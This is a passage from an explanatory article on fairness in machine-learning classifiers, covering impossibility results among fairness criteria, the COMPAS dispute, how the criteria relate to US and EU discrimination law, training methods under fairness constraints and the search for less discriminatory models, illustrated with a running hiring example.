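- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
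- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. Their proof can be followed with the numbers in the running example. Let x be the average score of unqualified applicants and y the average score of qualified ones, with the same values in both groups because of the balance conditions. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it:

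Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 700x + 300y = 300

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means every qualified applicant scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One would be to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help choose between applicants.

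Calibration also rules out equal average scores across groups, because each group's average must equal its base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a broader result for scores. When base rates differ, an imperfect score with any predictive value can keep at most one of these the same across groups: the distribution of scores, the distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, and the meaning of each score. The third screener in the table satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity without contradicting this result. Its rejections don't mean the same thing in each group, because 37% of the people it rejects from A are qualified, compared with 8.6% from B.

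### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers found conflicts of this kind among fairness criteria for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Smola and Smola. The subject returned to public attention in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied that the program met predictive parity, because defendants it rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

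Both were right. Chouldechova examined the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, of whom 51% and 39% had a recorded reoffence within two years. If precision and true-positive rates were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Here a positive prediction harms the person who receives it, so both differences worked against Black defendants.

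Chouldechova also calculated that if the program's precision for Black defendants were kept at 59%, the level for white defendants, it could match the false-positive rates only by missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ and equalize the error rates, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

### How severe the conflict is

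Smola and Smola also calculated the least unfairness that a useful decision rule must leave. Take the gap in selection rates and add the gap in true-positive rates or in false-positive rates, whichever is larger. In each group, the total must be at least:

|p_A − p_B| × |TPR − FPR|

If a model has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and the groups' base rates are 50% and 30%, the gaps between the groups must total at least 12 percentage points. The second screener in the table has exactly that total, all of it in selection rates. If the base rates were five points apart, the minimum would be three points, which few auditors could detect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows the same dependence on base rates for a platform that predicts clicks. When men and women were equally likely to click, meeting one criterion also met the others, but when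 their base rates differed, enforcing demographic parity made predictive parity much worse.

Smola and Smola then used two sets of income data and the COMPAS records to test methods that try to remove group information from a model's inputs. Most of these methods kept far less predictive information than the bound allows, so in practice developers may lose more of it because of their methods than because of the theorem's limit. In all 30 tests, equalized odds reduced predictive power only for decisions about the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

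In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues object that practitioners rarely need exact equality. They counted the combinations of precision, false-positive rates and false-negative rates that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point and across all pairs of base rates. Requiring exact equality left 3,640 combinations, while allowing differences of up to ten points left 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

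The running example is right at that limit. The employer could meet the five-point tolerance with a slightly better screener that had 85% precision and an 80% true-positive rate in A, and 80% precision and an 85% true-positive rate in B. The false-positive rates would be about 14% and 9%. But an unqualified applicant from A would still be one and a half times as likely to be selected as one from B, and the impact ratio would be only 0.68. Bell and colleagues did not include selection rates among their conditions, so meeting those conditions does not ensure that an employer satisfies the four-fifths rule.

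They also searched real data for groups of people a decision-maker could select while keeping all three measures close, with precision of up to 70%. Some of their results appear below, with the ratio of base rates added.

| Outcome | Base rates | Ratio | Share of people it is possible to select |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural 27.0%, urban 8.6% | 0.32 | None |
| Ukrainian exam | Male 10.7%, female 4.3% | 0.40 | None |
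| Ukrainian exam | Rural 10.4%, urban 6.3% | 0.61 | 5% to 20% |
| Maths exam, Ukraine | Rural 39.9%, urban 28.1% | 0.70 | 5% to 90% |
| Employment, New York | Male 48.7%, female 44.3% | 0.91 | Any |

The ratio of base rates seems a better guide to these results than the gap in points. The maths results differ by nearly 12 points and leave plenty of room for a fair selection, while the Ukrainian results for boys and girls differ by just over six and leave none. The search is also optimistic because it used everyone's actual outcome. Where it finds a fair selection, a developer would still have to train a model to find it from the information available beforehand.

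A model that passes every test on an auditor's list may still be unfair in a way the list omits. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ in any way, some further comparison will reveal a difference, no matter how many criteria the model already satisfies. Most such comparisons would not matter to anyone, so in practice it makes sense to choose criteria that suit the setting. Smola and Smola suggest prioritizing error rates in criminal justice and selection rates in hiring.

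### Which criterion resembles which law

Demographic parity is closest to the first step of a disparate-impact case, in which the plaintiff usually compares selection rates. Yeom and Tschantz point out that this criterion leaves out business necessity. If a job needs physical strength, a model that must select men and women at equal rates cannot predict strength accurately. Equalized odds and predictive parity do permit a gap in selection rates that reflects a gap in recorded outcomes. Calibration resembles the evidence in an employer's validation study, and Chouldechova notes that it has long been an accepted standard of fairness in psychological and educational testing.

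The conflict is therefore easier for a court to handle than for a developer. A court considers the disparity before the justification, so it can find that a model has unequal selection rates but is still lawful. If a developer turns both comparisons into constraints on the same model, there may be no model that satisfies them. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity, though they recognise that many legal frameworks use it because it needs no labels.

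None of the three criteria corresponds to disparate treatment. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 US legal actions over algorithms. In one, the EEOC alleged that recruiting software used by the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such a rule treats people differently because of age and sex, whatever the error rates. In another, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that facial recognition at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was especially likely to mistake Black, Latino, Asian and female customers for shoplifters. That complaint is close to a claim of unequal false-positive rates, but it did not come from employment law.

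European law fits the criteria no better. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) discusses *Kalliri*, a case about a rule that barred anyone shorter than 1.70 metres from applying to the police. A classifier that applied this rule perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity when measured against the label "at least 1.70 metres tall". The rule still falls within indirect discrimination because it excludes far more women than men. Its legality depends on whether the police need tall recruits, which error rates cannot show.

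Weerts and colleagues add that a claimant can raise a suspicion of indirect discrimination without any statistics. Whether a given metric value would make a system lawful usually depends on the context. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reach a similar conclusion from how European courts weigh context. They propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity as evidence for judges to consider.

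### Whether to trust the recorded outcomes

Equalized odds and predictive parity are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them. In the COMPAS data, the label was a recorded reoffence, and many offences never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the recorded base rates will differ even when both groups offend at the same rate.

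Yeom and Tschantz take two opposing assumptions from Friedler and colleagues. Under "what you see is what you get", the records accurately reflect the quality that matters, such as the ability to do a job. Under "we're all equal", that quality is distributed identically in every group, and any difference between groups in the records is an error. They then ask whether a model amplifies disparity, meaning that the gap in its selection rates is larger than the true gap between groups.

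The two assumptions lead to different criteria. If everyone is equal, any gap in selection rates amplifies disparity, so the model should meet demographic parity. If the records are accurate, equalized odds is enough to prevent amplification. It makes the gap in selection rates equal to the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which cannot exceed 1. Predictive parity does not prevent amplification. The employer in the running example could keep precision at 80% in both groups while selecting 500 people from A and only five from B.

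Suppose again that 400 people in group B were qualified but past supervisors had recorded 100 of them as failures. The true gap between the groups would then be ten points, half the screener's 20-point gap in selection rates. An auditor who trusted the records would see a 20-point gap in base rates and conclude that the screener had not amplified the gap. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often true, and they offer intermediate versions in which the user sets how biased the records are. Usually nobody can measure true quality, so the choice of setting rests on judgement or on evidence from outside the dataset.

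*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) goes further and adjusts the data to represent a world in which outcomes do not depend on the protected attribute. Base rates in that world are equal, so the criteria no longer conflict. The adjustment is justified if past discrimination and biased data collection explain the entire gap in real base rates. Some evidence suggests that equalizing base rates can hide remaining disparities. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from audit studies.

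Past discrimination can also produce differences between groups that are recorded accurately. In *Griggs*, the gap in high-school graduation rates was real. Objecting to a classifier that reproduces such differences is a claim about who should bear the burden of past injustice, which more accurate labels cannot settle.

### Preserving inequality or changing it

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort the criteria by how they treat existing inequality. Bias-preserving metrics, such as equalized odds, take the recorded outcomes as the standard and require the model to match them about equally well for each group. Bias-transforming metrics, such as demographic parity, compare the decisions themselves and do not accept existing differences as a neutral starting point. A model that reproduced every label perfectly would satisfy equalized odds and predictive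 parity however unequal the labels were, but it would satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates were equal across groups.

The main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set A-level grades when the pandemic stopped exams in 2020. It fitted pupils' grades to their school's past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak records received lower grades than they deserved. This hurt Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils disproportionately. After a public outcry, officials raised grades to match teachers' predictions, which corrected the error for individual pupils but did not address the reasons some schools had done badly for years.

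Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that hold groups back as well as treating like cases alike. They recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people and say that anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric should be ready to justify the resulting disparity. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) supports this reading and cites a scholar who finds the same aim in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

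The metrics do not always do what their category names suggest. As with the four-fifths rule, an employer can meet demographic parity just by rejecting more people from group A, which does not address why fewer people in group B were qualified. Yeom and Tschantz mention research showing that a loan can harm a borrower who later defaults. Applying a bias-preserving metric can also reduce inequality if the previous model made the gap wider than the records justified.

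Decisions can change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their conduct to the rule used to judge them, as applicants might train for a qualification once employers reward it. It proves that some rules then achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even if the groups face different costs. Chouldechova's equation implies that an imperfect classifier can do this only if the rule has made the groups' base rates equal. To use this result, an employer would need to know how applicants in each group respond to its hiring rule, which past hiring records alone are unlikely to show.

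## Training a classifier under a fairness constraint

A developer who has chosen a fairness criterion can write it into the training problem as a constraint. For the four-fifths rule and two groups, the problem is to minimize the share of wrong decisions while keeping

s_B ≥ 0.8 × s_A and s_A ≥ 0.8 × s_B

where s_A and s_B are the groups' selection rates. Group A has the higher rate in the running example, so only the inequality on the left matters there.

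The employer in that example could raise its impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by selecting 100 more people from B or 125 fewer from A. The effect on accuracy depends on which people it adds or drops.

| Change | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Add 100 from B, 30 of them qualified | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 82% |
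| Drop 125 from A at random, 100 of them qualified | 375 | 300 | 0.80 | 80.25% |
| Drop the 125 lowest scorers from A, 65 of them qualified | 375 | 300 | 0.80 | 83.75% |

If 30 of the 100 extra people from B are qualified, the employer corrects 30 mistakes and makes 70 new ones, so its correct decisions fall from 1,680 to 1,640. Selecting all 60 qualified people it had wrongly rejected, plus 40 others, would raise correct decisions to 1,700, or 85% accuracy. But a model that could identify those 60 would probably have selected them already.

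The employer can also mix the two approaches. If it drops *a* people from A and adds *b* people from B, it reaches 0.8 whenever *b* + 0.8*a* is at least 100. A training method has to choose among these combinations, usually by searching for the one that reduces accuracy the least.

### Why the constraint is hard to optimize

Training programs usually adjust a model's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces error. This works best on convex problems, where averaging the weights of two permitted models always gives another permitted model. In these problems, a model that no small permitted change can improve is already the best solution.

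A limit on the impact ratio is not a convex constraint, as an invented example shows. Applicants take a maths test and a writing test, each marked out of 10. In group A, half the applicants score 10 on both tests and half score 0 on both. In group B, half score 10 in maths and 0 in writing, and the other half do the reverse. A model that uses only the maths test, with a cut-off of 6, selects half of each group, and so does a model that uses only the writing test. But a model that averages the two tests, with the same cut-off, gives everyone in B a 5, so it selects half of A and nobody from B. Its impact ratio is 0, although it is the average of two models that each have a ratio of 1.

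The constraint is also hard to train under because a group's selection rate changes in jumps. The rate stays the same as the model's boundary moves, until the boundary passes an applicant. Between jumps the slope is zero, so the program can't use it to choose which way to move the boundary. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) describe both difficulties and conclude that the problem is very hard to solve as written.

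Developers have applied fairness constraints by changing the data before training, what the program optimizes during training, or how scores become decisions afterwards. The best-known methods date from 2014 to 2019.

### Before training: testing and repairing the inputs

If nothing in an applicant's file reveals their group, no model that uses the file can treat the groups very differently. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues used this idea to develop a test for disparate impact and a way to remove it. Their paper is the preprint of the 2015 paper that Watkins and Chen criticize.

 

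The test trains a program to predict group membership from the other inputs and measures its balanced error, which is the average of its error rates in the two groups. Guessing gives 50%. To see how this relates to the four-fifths rule, suppose someone guesses that everyone the screener selected is from A and everyone it rejected is from B. In the running example they would be wrong about 30% of B and 50% of A, a balanced error of 40%. More generally, if the screener selects a share β of group B and its impact ratio is 0.8 or less, it must select at least 1.25β of group A. The balanced error of the guess is then at most:

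(β + 1 − 1.25β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8

When β is 30%, the limit is a balanced error of 46.25%. If no program can predict group from the inputs with an error that low, then no model that uses those inputs and selects 30% of B can break the rule.

The test covers every possible model, but its reliability depends on the program used to predict group, because a stronger program might succeed where a weaker one failed. The test is also of little use for very selective employers. If an employer selects 1% of group B, the limit is 49.9%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

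When the inputs fail the test, the repair changes them so that each one has the same distribution in both groups. For each input, it finds an applicant's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the value at that rank in a distribution midway between the two groups' distributions. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented exam scores that average 550 for women and 400 for men. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are equally far above their groups' averages, relative to the spread of scores, so both receive 625. The repair preserves the ranking within each group and leaves the labels unchanged. A developer who wants to keep more of the original information can move each value only part of the way.

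The developer then trains an ordinary model on the repaired data. The model doesn't take the protected attribute as an input, but someone must still know each new applicant's group to repair their scores. The loss of accuracy varies widely. On US census records, a full repair by gender reduced balanced accuracy (100% minus the balanced error in predicting the outcome) from about 74% to 72%. On German credit records, a full repair by age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing.

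The repair handles only inputs with a natural order, so the experiments dropped unordered categories. It also treats each input separately, so it can miss differences between groups in how inputs combine. In the maths and writing example, half of each group scores 10 on each test, so there is nothing to repair, but a model that averages the tests still rejects everyone in B. The prediction test could detect this, because the two scores together reveal an applicant's group.

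### During training: a substitute for the selection rate

Zafar and colleagues left the data alone and replaced the difficult constraint with an easier one. They measure how far each applicant lies from the model's boundary, counting the distance as positive for people the model selects and negative for people it rejects. They then limit the covariance between this distance and group membership:

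−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ ≤ c

Here dᵢ is an applicant's distance, zᵢ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, z̄ is the average of zᵢ, N is the number of applicants, and c is a limit the developer chooses. For a linear model, the distance is a linear function of the weights, so this constraint is convex and standard software can handle it.

The developer uses features, labels and protected attributes to train an ordinary model that doesn't need the protected attributes to make decisions. Methods that use protected attributes only in training are called disparate learning processes.

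In one experiment on 4,000 synthetic records, an unconstrained model had an accuracy of 87% and selected 33% of one group and 74% of the other. A moderate limit brought the rates to 44% and 62%, an impact ratio of 0.71, which is still below four-fifths, and lowered accuracy to 82%. A tighter limit made the rates almost equal but lowered accuracy to 74%. The developer cannot set a ratio of 0.8 directly and has to try different values of the limit, c, until one produces it.

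A covariance of zero means only that the two groups have the same average distance from the boundary, counting distances below it as negative. Suppose half of group A lies one unit above the boundary and half one unit below. In group B, 10% lie nine units above and 90% one unit below. Both averages are zero, so the model meets the strictest possible limit, but it selects 50% of A and 10% of B. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that zero covariance does not guarantee equal rates.

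They also offer a version that minimizes covariance while keeping the model's loss within a set margin of the lowest achievable. They present it as a way to respect business necessity, though it more closely resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

### During training: changing the cost of each mistake

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to work with the selection rates themselves. They add a penalty to the error whenever the model breaks the constraint. For the four-fifths rule, the program minimizes:

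error + λ × (0.8 × s_A − s_B)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Because selection rates are averages over people, the program can divide the penalty among individual applicants. With groups of equal size, selecting anyone from A costs a little extra, and selecting anyone from B costs a little less.

Suppose an ordinary mistake adds 1 to the loss, selecting an applicant from A adds 0.08, and selecting one from B subtracts 0.10. If an applicant has a probability q of being qualified, the expected loss from rejecting them is q. The expected loss from selecting them is (1 − q) + 0.08 if they are from A and (1 − q) − 0.10 if they are from B. Selecting them therefore gives the lower expected loss when q is above 54% in A or 45% in B, compared with 50% for everyone without these adjustments.

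The program trains a model with these costs, measures the selection rates, and raises the penalty if the ratio is still too low or lowers it if the ratio is higher than required. It then repeats the process with a new model. The method is called a reduction because it turns a fairness problem into a series of ordinary training problems, which any training software that accepts different costs for different people can handle.

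The result is a collection of models, and the employer picks one at random for each decision. This randomness avoids the problem caused by the lack of convexity. In the two-test example, tossing a coin to choose between the maths and writing tests selects half of each group, whereas averaging the tests selects nobody from B. However, two identical applicants can get different decisions. A developer who wants a single model can try a range of penalties and keep the best result, but the number of combinations of penalties grows quickly with the number of groups.

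The method needs the protected attribute during training, but the finished models can make predictions without it. A model without group membership as an input can only approximate the 54% and 45% thresholds, by relying on inputs that correlate with group. The method handles demographic parity and equalized odds but not predictive parity. It requires the denominator of each rate to be fixed in advance, and the denominator of precision is the number of people the model selects.

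Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar-exam results and occupations. It matched or beat them, within statistical uncertainty. Among older techniques that adjust the training data, reweighting records often left a substantial disparity, and changing labels often reduced accuracy more than necessary.

The approach is still in use. Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit includes it, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends it to classifiers with more than two possible outcomes.

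### During training: hard constraints on a smooth curve

Newer work returns to the idea of a substitute but makes it much more faithful. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replace each yes-or-no decision with a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as an applicant's score passes the cut-off. If t is the applicant's distance above the cut-off, they start with a ramp:

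φ(t) = min(max(0, t + 0.5), 1)

They then round off the ramp's corners so that it has a slope everywhere. Multiplying t by a large number, such as 50, makes the ramp steep enough to resemble the original jump. The average of φ in each group stands in for its selection rate, and the program trains the model subject to:

0.8 × (average φ in A) − (average φ in B) ≤ 0

together with the same condition with the groups reversed. This is a hard constraint, meaning that the program must satisfy it. Many earlier methods only added a penalty for unfairness, and the developer had to find the right penalty by trial and error.

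Unlike Zafar's distances, φ cannot go above 1, so a few outstanding applicants cannot offset a low selection rate. If every applicant's φ is within 0.05 of either 0 or 1, each group's average is within five percentage points of its true selection rate. The true gap can then exceed the measured gap by at most ten points. The paper puts this margin at five points, but its proof rescales φ to run from −1 to 1 without also doubling the 0.05.

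The problem is still not convex, so the program may return a model that is not the best available. In practice, the steep curves produced ratios very close to those requested, while a gentler S-shaped curve fell well short. Training on the census data took over six hours on a laptop, compared with two and a half for the covariance method.

The task with the census data is to predict who earns more than $50,000. This is a demanding test because 31% of the men and 11% of the women did, so a model that got every answer right would have an impact ratio of 0.36. With the ratio held at 0.8, accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 75.6% for predicting that nobody earns that much. When Khatti and colleagues added a second fairness constraint, accuracy fell to 75.7%, hardly better than that baseline.

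The other dataset, on who passes the bar exam, is less informative. The recorded pass rates already had a ratio of 0.78, so the constraint changed little, and the model's 90.1% accuracy was only one point better than predicting that everyone passes. The model is also defined to take the protected attribute as an input, so an employer would need to know each applicant's group to use it.

### After training: a cut-off for each group

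The simplest correction keeps the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. In the earlier bell-curve example, scores average 60 in group A and 55 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10. A shared cut-off of 60 selects 50% of A and 31% of B. Lowering B's cut-off to 57.5 selects 40% of B and raises the ratio of B's selection rate to A's to 0.8. The developer needs only the scores and the applicants' groups, and the correction takes minutes. But the employer must know each applicant's group when it decides and openly hold the groups to different standards, which makes this the legally riskiest method in US hiring.

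Equalized odds is harder because one cut-off per group has to match both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, solved this by plotting the first rate against the second, which gives each group a curve as its cut-off moves. If the two curves cross at a useful point, the employer can choose the pair of cut-offs that puts both groups there. Otherwise, it can reach points below a curve by choosing at random between two cut-offs. The method selects the best point that both groups can reach.

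The same idea works for a model that gives only yes-or-no answers. The screener in the running example has a true-positive rate of 80% in both groups, but its false-positive rate is 20% in A and 8.6% in B. No random adjustment can bring A's false-positive rate down to 8.6% without also lowering A's true-positive rate. The most accurate solution is to raise B's false-positive rate to 20%. The employer randomly rejects about 10 of the 300 people it had selected from B and randomly selects about 90 of the 700 it had rejected. On average, it still selects 240 qualified people from B, along with 80 more unqualified people than before.

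This meets equalized odds, but overall accuracy falls from 84% to 80%. Accuracy in B falls from 88% to 80%, the same as in A, and nothing improves for A. Hardt and colleagues recognize that overall performance is determined by the group the model predicts worst. They regard this as an advantage, because poor predictions then hurt the employer, who has a reason to collect better information about that group. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) is less favourable, noting that performance after this kind of correction is never better than in the weakest group and often worse.

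The correction uses only the score and the protected attribute, so it cannot recover information that the original model ignored. Hardt and colleagues prove that this limitation doesn't matter if the original score is the best possible one, but few real scores are. Agarwal and colleagues found that the method removed nearly all the disparity but sometimes made more errors than the reductions approach at a similar level of fairness.

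They also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. Setting a separate cut-off for each group is enough to meet it, without random choices. The screener in the running example already meets it.

### Levelling down

All these methods compare one group with another, so they can succeed by making the better-off group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down when the loss to one group doesn't help the other. Dropping 125 people from group A is a clear case, because the employer still selects the same 300 people from B.

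Levelling down is common because it often meets the constraint with the smallest loss of accuracy. A model's predictions are least certain for people near the cut-off, so changing those decisions reduces accuracy the least. In the running example, dropping the 125 lowest scorers from A gives an accuracy of 83.75%, compared with 82% for adding 100 people from B. A program that maximizes accuracy would therefore make the cuts rather than the additions. If it could combine them, it would probably do some of each, like the reductions method with its thresholds of 54% and 45%.

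Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the example code from two popular toolkits. In Fairlearn, they ran the reductions method on census data under three fairness criteria, allowing larger decision trees than the original example did. Each time, the program narrowed the gap by raising the rate for one sex and lowering it for the other. They found the same pattern in IBM's AI Fairness 360, where some of the other examples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data. Users can easily miss the losses because fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

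Whether a loss counts as levelling down depends on the setting. If the employer has exactly 800 jobs to fill, it can reach 0.8 by selecting 56 fewer people from A and giving their places to people from B. In cancer screening, a main example in the paper, missing more cancers in white patients does not help to find any in Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead of limiting the gap. If the employer had to select at least 40% of B, cutting people from A would not help it comply. The employer would select 100 more people from B, keep everyone it had selected from A, and accept 82% accuracy. An employer without room for 100 more people could not do this.

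Even then, some individuals may have the same complaint as before. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) considers correcting a racially biased policing model by lowering the risk scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the groups' average scores match. The model remains unfair to the members whose scores stayed the same. Likewise, if 30 of the 100 people the employer adds from B are qualified, another 30 qualified people from B are still rejected.

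### New applicants and other cut-offs

A model that meets a constraint on its training data may not meet it in use, and the simplest reason is chance. Suppose a model's true selection rates are 50% for A and 40% for B, a ratio of 0.8, which is exactly at the limit. In a new round of applicants, random variation will push the observed ratio below the limit about half the time. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the true ratio would have to be about 0.87 for the employer to pass 95% of the time. With 100 from each group, the employer would pass slightly less than 95% of the time even if the true rates were equal.

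A classifier that meets a fairness constraint on its training records may not meet it on new data, because training can produce a model that satisfies the constraint on those particular records partly by luck. Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how much the selection rates can differ on new data from the same population. For most types of model, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training records from the group, so halving it takes four times as many records. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small minorities, whom the constraint is often meant to protect.

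Very flexible models can make the constraint meaningless. If a model memorizes every label in its training data, its error rates there are zero in every group, so it meets equalized odds on that data however it treats new applicants. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review by Zietlow and colleagues of fairness methods for image recognition. None of these methods had used separate data to measure error rates, and on new images most of them narrowed the gap between groups by finding fewer true cases in every group.

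The applicants may also change. If the employer kept the separate cut-offs of 60 for A and 57.5 for B, and the average score in B fell from 55 to 53 the next year, it would select 33% of B instead of 40%, and the ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.65.

Even with separate cut-offs, the ratio depends on how selective the employer is. If the employer raised both cut-offs by ten points, to 70 and 67.5, it would select 16% of A and 11% of B, and the ratio would be 0.67. The method of Khatti and colleagues has this weakness too, since it enforces the ratio at a single cut-off. A full repair of the final score would avoid it, because the two groups would have the same distribution of scores and equal selection rates at any shared cut-off. A developer using any other method would need to set the cut-off before training, check the ratio on records the program has not seen, and check it again whenever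 the employer changes the cut-off.

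## Searching for a less discriminatory model

Training under a fairness constraint sets a limit on disparity and accepts whatever accuracy remains. The third step of a US disparate-impact case is instead to look for an alternative that performs as well as the challenged practice but has a smaller disparity. When the practice is a classifier, anyone with the training data can search for one by building thousands of alternatives and measuring the performance and disparity of each.

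### Equally accurate models that select different people

The search can succeed because of model multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform about equally well but decide differently about individuals. In the running example, the employer's screener makes 320 mistakes in 2,000 decisions. Another screener could make the same number of mistakes about different people:

| | Original screener | Alternative |
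| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected from A | 500, of whom 400 qualified | 450, of whom 375 qualified |
| Selected from B | 300, of whom 240 qualified | 360, of whom 270 qualified |
| Wrong decisions | 320 | 320 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The alternative selects 30 more qualified people and 30 more unqualified people in group B, and 25 fewer of each in group A.

Black, Koepke and colleagues explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that models with the same error rate can distribute their errors across the population differently, unless they already predict as well as the data allow. Much of this variation comes from chance, such as which records a model is trained on and in what order. The rest comes from developers' choices that have no clear right answer, such as which inputs to include and how to fill in missing values.

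A program that maximizes only accuracy doesn't take disparity into account when two models are equally accurate, so a developer who stops at the first good model will get a small disparity only by luck. Black and colleagues think a less discriminatory model almost always exists, though they don't promise it will be much less discriminatory.

### The procedure

A basic search has six steps:

1. Choose a baseline, usually the model the firm uses now, and decide how much worse an alternative may perform.
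2. Divide the records into a training set, an evaluation set and a test set.
3. Train many candidates on the training set, varying the random seed, the inputs or the type of model.
4. Discard candidates whose performance on the evaluation set falls outside the tolerance.
5. Rank the rest by disparity, and keep adding candidates until more are unlikely to help enough to justify their cost.
6. Measure the winner on the test set, which played no part in choosing it.

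Some lenders already build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1% to 2%, according to interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026).

The final step matters because the model with the lowest measured gap among many candidates has usually benefited from random error. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap in selection rates of 10 points, and measuring each one adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The lowest measured gap would typically be about five points, or about 3.5 with 1,000 models. The developer would seem to have removed most of the disparity, but the chosen model's gap would be about 10 points when measured on fresh data.

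### Retraining at random

The simplest way to generate candidates is to train the same kind of model repeatedly. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried this on the US census income data and the German credit records. For each search they drew 100 models, most trained on different random samples of the training data. They picked the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on the evaluation set and compared it on the test set with the average of the 100.

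Utility, the measure of performance here, is the true-positive rate minus a multiple of the false-positive rate. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees.

| Data and type of model | Change in gap, points | Change in utility, points | How often the winner also had the smallest gap on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census, decision tree | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Census, logistic regression | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
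| Census, random forest | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| German credit, decision tree | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1% |
| German credit, logistic regression | −1.4 | −0.6 | 2% |
| German credit, random forest | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1% |

On the census data, every reduction in the gap was statistically significant, and the random forest improved on both measures. The logistic regression lost a significant amount of utility because this search did not discard weak candidates. A developer who followed the fourth step above might have had to accept a smaller reduction in the gap.

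None of the German credit reductions was significant. Choosing with the evaluation set was barely more likely to find the fairest of the 100 models than a random pick, which would find it about 1% of the time. The dataset has only 1,000 people, and the models' disparities were small to begin with.

Even on the census data, the search often rejected a model that later proved fairer than the one selected. Some scholars have suggested that considering and rejecting a less discriminatory model should count against a firm. Laufer and colleagues object that a firm searching in good faith will often reject such a model.

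Larger experiments found more variation. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on census, employment and mortgage data. For a given dataset and type of model, the gap in selection rates between white and other applicants often differed by about 20 percentage points between the fairest and least fair models. Accuracy usually varied by less than five points. However, the researchers trained on 45 different samples of each dataset, so a firm with a single dataset would probably see a narrower range.

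### Solving for the least discriminatory model

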